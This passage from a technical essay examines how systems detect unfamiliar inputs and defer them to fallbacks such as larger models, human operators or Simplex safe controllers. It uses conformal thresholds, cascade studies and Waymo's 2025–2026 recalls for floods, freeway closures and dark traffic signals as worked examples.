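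*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with OpenVLA, one of the policies in the SAFE study. The Mahalanobis distance's balanced accuracy fell from 0.670 on seen tasks to 0.513 on unseen ones (guessing gives 0.5). The paper also criticises SAFE for labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly but fails to place it in a bowl, the correct grasp still counts as a failure in training.

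The alternative requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed that in a successful one, and that scores be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The resulting monitor raised alarms close to the moment human annotators marked as the start of the failure. It was over 2,000 times faster than a monitor that used a large vision-language model to judge the run.

### Thresholds under new conditions

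SAFE and VLA-FAIL set their thresholds by conformal prediction, a method that limits false alarms without assuming a particular distribution of scores. With a constant threshold, it works as follows:

1. The developer records 19 successful runs and notes the highest score in each.
2. The second-highest of these 19 values becomes the threshold.
3. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking.
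4. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

SAFE's threshold varies during the run, but its guarantee is similar. It covers only successful runs, so it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. Step 3 fails if conditions change. For example, clutter on the table may raise the scores of successful runs and cause false alarms, or change the features of failing runs so that their scores stay low.

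*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE under such changes, including new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions on a real robot arm. SAFECAST adds runs with extra objects or reworded instructions to the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold. It reruns the policy under each altered condition, because the policy's actions might change too.

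The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Monitor | Simulation, π0 | Simulation, OpenVLA | Robot, π0 | Robot, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

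SAFECAST beat SAFE in every column. With π0 on the real robot, however, both had a lower F1 than a monitor that raised an alarm on every run. That monitor's recall is 1, so its F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of runs failed. It would be useless in practice because it would also stop every successful run, which has little effect on F1 when most runs fail. Still, 0.41 is a poor result for a monitor intended to catch failures, even though the figures are averages over nine thresholds, including some that a developer might never use.

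The monitor's training data was also a problem. For π0 on the real robot, adding altered runs only when setting the threshold raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45. Adding them only when training the monitor raised it to 0.58, higher than doing both. Doing both scored higher on the researchers' other measure, a form of AUROC restricted to the thresholds they tried.

A developer can collect many of the altered runs in simulation, where failures do little harm. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a monitor trained in simulation, with its threshold set on real runs, did better than one trained and calibrated only on real runs. The developer still has to choose the alterations. Even if the training data include extra objects and reworded instructions, a loose gripper or a dirty lens may still be new to both the policy and the monitor.

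### When the base is a useful reference

All these monitors are narrow models too, because their features, failure examples or thresholds come from a limited set of conditions. Using the base model as a reference reduces this problem when an input is missing from the fine-tuning data but is of a kind that was common in pretraining. For example, if a user sends an ordinary recipe to a legal model, the base model already assigns it a reasonable probability, so the developer need not have anticipated recipes.

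The base model helps less when the input was also rare in pretraining, as with deliberately misspelled spam. Its features also helped little with news on a new topic, because they placed new and familiar topics close together. Comparison with the base model also does not directly reveal ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs.

For robots, a broadly trained base model may be a poor guide to whether a movement will succeed. Rajaprakash and colleagues fine-tuned π0 because the original version completed no runs in their preliminary tests. A fine-tuned policy would probably disagree with such a base model even when the policy was working well. VLA-FAIL, SAFE and SAFECAST all use the deployed policy's own features or plans, and none tests comparing that policy with its base model.

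The computation needed for monitoring depends on how the developer made the narrow model. A fine-tuned model and its base are usually the same size, so scoring a text with both takes roughly twice the computation of scoring it with one. A student trained from random weights has no base. Its teacher is the nearest substitute, but usually takes far more computation to run than the student.

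## Passing unfamiliar inputs to a fallback

A monitor's alarm prevents an error only if the system has a better option than using the narrowed model's output. The system can pass the input to a larger model or to a person. If it controls a machine, it can also hand over to a simple controller that keeps the machine safe. Larger models cost more to run, people are slow and few are available, and a simple controller can do little besides keep the machine safe.

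### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system by the share of inputs it answers and its error rate on those. Suppose a model gets 40 of 800 high-confidence answers wrong and 60 of 200 low-confidence ones. Its error rate is 10% if it answers everything and 5% if it answers only the 800, but then a fifth of the inputs get no answer. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that a developer can set the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or set the share answered and minimise the error rate.

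A single confidence threshold works badly when familiar and unfamiliar inputs arrive together. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other question sets. At 60% confidence, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the other sets. A threshold that suits SQuAD therefore lets through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

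Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained one version on SQuAD alone and another on SQuAD plus a question set that did not appear in the test. The table shows how many questions each system could answer at a given accuracy.

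| Basis for answering | Share answered at 80% accuracy | Share answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

More than half of the calibrator's gain was possible without unfamiliar data. But at 90% accuracy, even the better calibrator answered fewer than half as many questions as a perfect one could. Abstaining on every unfamiliar question would also discard correct answers, because the model was right on 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the five other sets.

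### The worked example with a fallback

In the first section's illustrative example, one input in 100 was rare. The general model got 4% of common inputs and 10% of rare ones wrong, while the narrowed model got 2% and 60% wrong. We now add a detector that flags 80% of rare inputs and 5% of common ones, and the general model answers the inputs it flags. We assume that, among common inputs and among rare ones, flagging is unrelated to whether either model would make an error.

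| Inputs (illustrative) | Number per 100,000 | Answered by | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, not flagged | 94,050 | Narrowed model | 1,881 |
| Common, flagged | 4,950 | General model | 198 |
| Rare, flagged | 800 | General model | 80 |
| Rare, not flagged | 200 | Narrowed model | 120 |
| All | 100,000 | | 2,279 |

The system passes 5.75% of inputs to the general model, and 14% of those are rare. Its total error is about 2.28%, compared with 2.58% for the narrowed model alone and 4.06% for the general model alone. If the narrowed model costs a sixteenth as much to run as the general one, as at Preply, the combination costs about 12% as much as using the general model for everything, excluding the detector.

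Error on rare inputs falls from 60% to 20%, which is still twice the general model's rate. Most of the remaining errors come from the 200 rare inputs that the detector missed. With the detector, the system does less harm than the general model as long as a rare error is less than about 19 times as harmful as a common one, up from about four times without it.

False alarms raise total error slightly in this example because the general model is worse on common inputs. Deferring the same share of inputs (5.75%) at random would have raised total error to 2.67%. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) argues that a cascade's value depends on how strongly deferral coincides with the small model's errors. A real detector could do better than the one in the example if its false alarms fell mostly on common inputs that the narrowed model gets wrong.

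### When confidence is enough to choose a larger model

A cascade runs a cheap model first and passes some inputs to a more expensive one, as NoScope did with video frames. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for two models:

defer if P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > cost of deferral

The developer chooses the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies running the large model. In the example above, deferring to the large model raises accuracy by 50 percentage points on a rare input and lowers it by 2 on a common one.

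The small model's confidence estimates only the second probability in the rule. That is enough if the large model is equally reliable on every input, because deferral then helps most where the small model is weakest. But confidence alone fails if the large model has weak areas of its own. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small general image classifier with a larger one trained mainly on dogs. Deferral by confidence could send the larger model pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the small model.

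Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of rare inputs. They trained two networks on 100 classes, some with 500 images each and others with 50, and then tested them on equal numbers of every class. The larger network did better on the classes with fewer images. They also trained a small additional network to predict when the larger network would be right and the smaller one wrong, and this worked better than confidence for deciding when to defer. But the additional network needs labelled examples, and in a further test it overfitted them.

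### Cascades of language models

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades drawn from eight language models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of deciding when to defer. At equal budgets, cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

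Bouchard also shows why a score that predicts the small model's errors well can still be a poor basis for deferral. For two models, the accuracy gained over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates, is:

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the large model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a₁ is 70%, a₂ is 90% and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the score carries no information about the large model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 points. If the score mostly reflects difficulties that both models share, AUROC₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 3.6 points because the large model also gets many of the deferred questions wrong.

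Some small models give no usable signal of when they are wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found nearly zero token entropy for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which tested cascades for scoring students' work, no threshold on the confidence of one small model, Gemini Lite, brought the cascade close to the large model's accuracy. Deferral can also make a cascade less accurate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports this for one type of hallucination, at every deferral rate above zero.

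### When deferral falls as errors rise

These language-model tests mostly used ordinary benchmark questions. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested what happens to an image cascade when conditions change. They trained a small and a large network on clean photographs, set the confidence threshold at 0.7 and then damaged the test images with noise, blur or simulated weather. They found three kinds of failure:

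- **Poor choice of what to defer.** With mild noise on ten-class images, the large network was right on 84% and the small one on 67%. But the small network's confidence had become a much worse guide to its errors, and the cascade lost about 19 points that better deferral could have recovered.
- **A fallback that fails too.** With severe noise on 100-class images, both networks were right less than 10% of the time.
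- **Too little deferral.** As the ten-class images became gradually more degraded, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, while the share of deferred images fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%.

The drop in deferral is the most worrying result for a developer monitoring the deployed system, because a lower deferral rate and steadier answers would suggest that the inputs had become easier.

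The study's claim that the cascade cut emissions tenfold on the 100-class images is doubtful, because the cascade deferred almost 79% of the undamaged images yet reportedly emitted less than the small network alone. The deferral and accuracy figures do not depend on the emissions estimate.

Developers can also train the small model to defer better, but this may further narrow the range of inputs it handles well. *Gatekeeper* (2025), whose training method Mitra and colleagues used, trains the small model to assign low confidence to examples it gets wrong. The paper describes the result as unlearning complex queries in favour of easier ones. This is sensible while deferral works, but it makes the small model less able to answer a complex query that it fails to pass on.

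### Conformal thresholds

A confidence threshold of 0.7 has no fixed relation to any error rate. Conformal prediction, which some robot monitors use to limit false alarms, can supply one. In Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, it decides when a small language model may answer a multiple-choice question:

1. The developer has the small model answer each of n labelled questions 16 times.
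2. Each possible answer gets a score, which is 1 minus the share of the 16 replies that chose it.
3. The developer sorts the scores of the correct answers from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error. With 199 questions and α = 10%, that is the 180th score.
4. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one answer remains, the system gives it. Otherwise it defers.

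Suppose the 16 replies to a question are ten As, four Bs, one C and one D. The scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.94 for both C and D. With a threshold of 0.5, only A remains, so the system answers A. With a threshold of 0.8, both A and B remain, so it defers.

The guarantee uses the same ranking argument as the robot monitors' thresholds. If the new question comes from the same source as the 199 others, the system keeps its correct answer at least 90% of the time. Dou and colleagues prove that, for a cascade of two models with the same α, the chance of committing to a single answer that is wrong is at most 2α, or 20%.

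The study tested the method on 18 benchmarks and four families of models. At α = 10%, the small Llama model answered 95.6% of the questions on an easy reading test and none on two of the hardest benchmarks. On two of eight Llama benchmarks, the final list of answers omitted the correct one 13.0% and 12.4% of the time, above the 10% target but within the 20% limit. The study set the large model's price at 2.7 times the small one's, so a cascade that answers less than 37% of questions with the small model costs more than running the large model alone.

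The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it does not protect rare inputs. If they make up 1% of traffic, the system can fail on every one of them and still be well within a 10% limit. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the questions that the small model answers. If that model answers 22% of questions and is wrong on 10% of all questions, it is wrong on 45% of those it answers.

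### Why the guarantee lapses

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new input could equally well have been any of the inputs used to set the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this no longer holds after the distribution changes. The new input's score may then be much more likely to land at the top of the ranking.

A change in the mix of inputs is enough to cause this. Suppose the conformal list includes the correct answer for 90.4% of common inputs and 50% of rare ones. With 1% rare inputs, the average is 90%, which meets the guarantee. If half of the inputs are rare, it falls to about 70%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found the same effect. The guarantee held on the original test images but failed after the researchers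 resampled them to change the share of each class.

If the developer knows how much more common each kind of input has become, they can weight the calibration examples to match. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) used weights to keep the success rate near its 90% target under gradual drift, while the ordinary method's rate fell far below the target for long periods. But weighting cannot help with a kind of input that has no calibration examples. The developer then has to collect and label some, which may take longer than the event that produced those inputs, such as a storm.

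### When every rare input arrives at once

The worked example assumed that rare inputs arrive at a steady rate of one in 100. In a storm, they might make up half of all traffic. If the detector works as well as before, it flags 80% of the rare half and 5% of the common half, so the share of inputs sent to the fallback rises from 5.75% to 42.5%, about seven times the usual load. About 94% of the alarms are correct, compared with 14% on an ordinary day, so dismissing false alarms would not reduce the load much.

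Suppose the general model can handle twice its usual load, and the narrowed model answers any inputs beyond that.

| System during the storm (illustrative) | Total error |
|---|---|
| General model alone | 7% |
| Narrowed model with detector, enough capacity | 11% |
| Narrowed model with detector, twice the usual capacity | 26% |
| Narrowed model alone | 31% |

Even with spare capacity of 100%, which would look generous on an ordinary day, the fallback can take only about a quarter of the inputs that the detector flags in the storm, and most of its benefit disappears.

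Better scheduling can help with some of this. *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns groups of requests to models together, within each model's capacity. When the researchers deliberately made the groups unfavourable, this performed up to 24% better than assigning each request separately. But better assignment cannot create capacity for seven times as many requests.

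### People as the fallback

A person can often handle inputs that no available model can, so some systems use one as the final fallback. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) tries a base model, then a larger one, and abstains in favour of a person if the larger model is still too uncertain. But companies cannot add trained people as quickly as computers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that a workload balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. People may also make more mistakes as work accumulates, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this in its deferral rule.

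Call centres estimate how many operators they need with the Erlang C formula. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators who help driverless cars. The chance that a caller has to wait is:

P(wait) = X / (X + sum of Aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

N is the number of operators, and A is the average number of calls that would be in progress if nobody had to wait. With A = 10 and N = 14, about 17% of callers wait. If calls last five minutes, the average wait over all callers is about 13 seconds.

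The formula works only while A is smaller than N. If a storm raises A to 74, in line with the sevenfold rise above, about 14.8 calls arrive each minute, but 14 operators can finish only 2.8. The queue grows by 12 cars a minute, so a car that calls after an hour joins a queue of about 720 and waits more than four hours.

The formula also assumes that calls are independent. In a large fleet, independent calls largely average out, so each additional car needs less spare capacity than the last. But a storm, or a power cut like the one that disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, affects many cars at once, and a larger fleet then produces more simultaneous calls instead of averaging them out. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) therefore models calls that arrive together and applies the results to remote operators for driverless taxis.

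Goodall estimates that about 19,000 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. About 31 cars in Boston would then need help at any moment. But about 147,000 vehicles are on Boston's roads at once, and if they all needed help together, the operators for the whole country would be far too few.

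A company therefore has to choose its staffing and its deferral rule together, and plan capacity for the worst event it intends to handle. It also has to decide what happens when nobody is free. *SARC* (2026), a framework for overseeing software agents, requires a default refusal if no operator can respond while the action is still reversible. This works for an agent about to delete a database, but a moving car cannot simply refuse to act, so it needs a fallback on board.

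### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s, provides such a fallback. It lets a machine use a controller that nobody has proved safe, under the supervision of parts that somebody has. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In a version that predicts the machine's movements, it works as follows:

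1. The advanced controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A decision module calculates which positions and speeds the machine could reach if it took that action.
3. If the safe controller could still prevent an accident from all of them, the module allows the action.
4. If not, the safe controller takes over.

The safe controller can be far less capable than the advanced one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, in which the safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental, because a simple controller is much easier to verify.

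For a car, the safe controller might only brake. At 15 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, a car needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres before the next check, so the module must brake when the clear road ahead is 24 metres or less. The module needs no confidence or OOD score because it checks where the proposed action leads, and it overrides a network that steers towards a wall however confident that network is.

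*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier designs left the safe controller in charge permanently after it took over. Its own design returns control to the neural network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network on the situations in which it failed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of verifying the safe controller in advance. This allows a more capable fallback, including another neural network, though the checks must still be sound.

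Every car has its own safe controller, so cars don't have to queue for one during a storm. But a storm can make the controller's physical assumptions wrong. If ice reduces braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car needs about 56 metres to stop, and a controller that still starts braking 24 metres away will brake too late. The controller also relies on the object detector, so if the detector misses a person lying in the road, the controller treats the road as clear and lets the car drive on.

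## Driverless cars in rare road conditions

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs distilled models on public roads, and regulators publish reports of some of its failures. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains large teacher models, including one for driving. These are too big to make decisions in a moving car, so Waymo distils the driving teacher into a smaller student. A separate validation layer checks the path the student proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer intervenes if the path risks a collision or breaks a physical limit or traffic law, much like the decision module in a Simplex design.

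The public record does not show whether distillation or narrow training caused any particular failure. Waymo says that its student models keep their teachers' superior performance, but gives no figures comparing the two. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, publishes recall reports written by the manufacturers. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on flooded roads and construction zones. The fault could lie in a map, in a rule for choosing between risks, or in a teacher that makes the same mistake as the student. Waymo could test the teacher by running it on a car's recordings of an incident. If the teacher would have stopped where the student drove on, distillation would be a likely cause.

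### Water that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek. Within two weeks, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

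The car detected the danger but responded wrongly, so a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and puddles are far more common than floods, so a controller trained mostly on common conditions might treat a flood as a large puddle. That would fit the incident, but the recall report does not explain why the car kept going.

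The report also omits what the validation layer did. A flooded lane may contain nothing to hit, so a path through it could pass a collision check. Waymo describes a similar difficulty with a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the lanes may be clear but the car should still turn round or take another route. For such cases, Waymo uses a model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model of images and language, to inform the faster driving software.

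### Closed freeway lanes

Some driverless cars have failed on freeways because they did not recognise the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists six incidents in Phoenix in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day. The report gives two possible reasons for the Bay Area incidents: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

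These two faults need different repairs. More examples of closures might help a car recognise them, but would do little to stop a car that recognises a closed lane from entering it to avoid a hazard in the open one. Waymo's June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

The table lists events before and after the update. The autumn incidents come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which takes them from the new recall documents. The dates of the California ban and the new recall come from *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) and *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times).

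| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six incidents at closed ramps in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 16–29 | Waymo updates all its driverless vehicles |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| October 1 – November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents |
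| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, with no final remedy yet |

The June update therefore did not fully fix the problem. Every driverless vehicle had received it more than three months before the October incidents, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. The update may still have helped, because the cars may have passed more closures in the autumn than in the spring. Engadget reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. Without the number of closures passed, we cannot tell from the two counts whether the cars got better or worse at handling them.

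The incidents also came in groups. In November, for example, three taxis entered the same closure on Route 101. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so one unusual arrangement of cones can make every passing car fail until somebody intervenes.

### Instructions that outlast the signal

Waymo's second recall, filed on November 19, concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Rivers reports that each recall appears to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies, in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, retells the company's account of a crash on May 8. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reports that something temporarily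 hid the officer from the car.

The car had recognised the signal and obeyed it, but the instruction to stop still applied when the officer was out of sight. A controller that chose each action from the current camera image alone could not follow such an instruction. Waymo's software combines sensor readings over time, so it has some memory, but it evidently did not keep applying this instruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

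School buses caused a similar problem. US drivers generally have to wait while a stopped school bus has its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its arm. The recall covered only software released on or after August 20, 2025 and before November 5. These dates suggest that an update introduced the fault, much as fine-tuning can damage an existing ability, though an update can change maps and rules as well as trained models. The problem may also extend beyond those releases. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations it knew of came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

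### The power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

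Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or send them back to depots. The overload thus came from many cars needing the same small group of people at once, as in the storm example.

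Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as periods of at least two minutes when a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that some of the stoppages had other causes, including ordinary traffic. It knows of two cars that emergency workers moved themselves.

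The cars detected their own uncertainty, requested help and stopped, so these failures were not silent. Waiting is cautious for one car at a dark junction, but it can block a city's streets when many cars do it together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

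Waymo's changes take advantage of the requests' common cause. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark an area as having no power so that cars there send fewer requests. This should keep the queue shorter, but people will also check fewer decisions, so the cars must handle dark junctions well on their own.

### Keeping the car among familiar inputs

A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. Operating limits, which the industry calls the operational design domain, set the areas, types of road and weather in which a car may drive. These limits reduce r, the share of rare inputs. If they kept cars away from nine in ten flooded roads, they would prevent roughly nine in ten flood failures, even if the car's response to water never improved. Limits can use maps, forecasts and notices of roadworks, so they do not depend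 on the car's models detecting the danger.

As its interim remedy for the flood recall, Waymo limited when and where its cars could drive. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude more times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

A month later, on May 20, a storm in Atlanta showed how such limits can fail. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, roads flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood warning, watch or advisory. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Pulling over is a common fallback for a car that should not continue, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that one passenger's taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park.

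Waymo told the newspaper that official alerts are only one of its sources on the weather. It did not answer a question about how its cars would respond to a flood that no weather forecast would predict, such as one from a burst water main. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, in Transport Topics, reports that the company then stopped service in five cities. Stopping service is safer than relying on the cars to recognise and avoid every flood, but it also prevents the trips they would have completed without trouble.

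Limits on types of road are easier to enforce because freeways do not appear unexpectedly, but deciding when to lift the limits is difficult. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it expands into a new area, introduces a new vehicle or makes an update that affects safety. Even so, its cars returned to freeways in June and were entering closed lanes again by October. After the California ban, Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

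A long suspension keeps Waymo's cars away from the closures the company needs to learn from. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace fully driverless miles, but it has said it will continue freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. These tests should at least provide new examples of closures, with a person able to take over.

### What the crash record measures

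Waymo's average safety record looks much better than this list of incidents. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times) cites a comparison based on 170 million driverless miles, in which Waymo was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo collected the data itself and says it compares its cars with statistically similar human driving.

The Los Angeles Times provides a partly independent check. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), it analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. This supports the claim that the cars are improving, but it does not test the comparison with human drivers, because it compares Waymo only with its own past.

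Even if Waymo's figures are right, they provide little evidence of how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. Waymo began driverless service on California freeways only in November 2025 and suspended it for more than a month the following spring, so encounters with freeway closures can make up only a small part of the 170 million miles. The record also excludes driving in conditions that Waymo had already ruled out.

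A crash rate also leaves out dangerous errors that happen to end without a crash. According to the company, none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury. Treating them as 11 independent trials, the exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit on the chance of a collision per incident:

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%

Eleven incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of almost one in four per incident. Some of the incidents happened together, so they are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones would be. The California DMV acted without waiting for a crash, calling the freeway operations an imminent hazard because cars kept entering zones where people were working.

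Waymo's construction-zone report gives the number of failures but not the number of closures the cars passed correctly, so it does not show their error rate on this kind of rare input. Regulators would learn more from that rate than from the number of failures.
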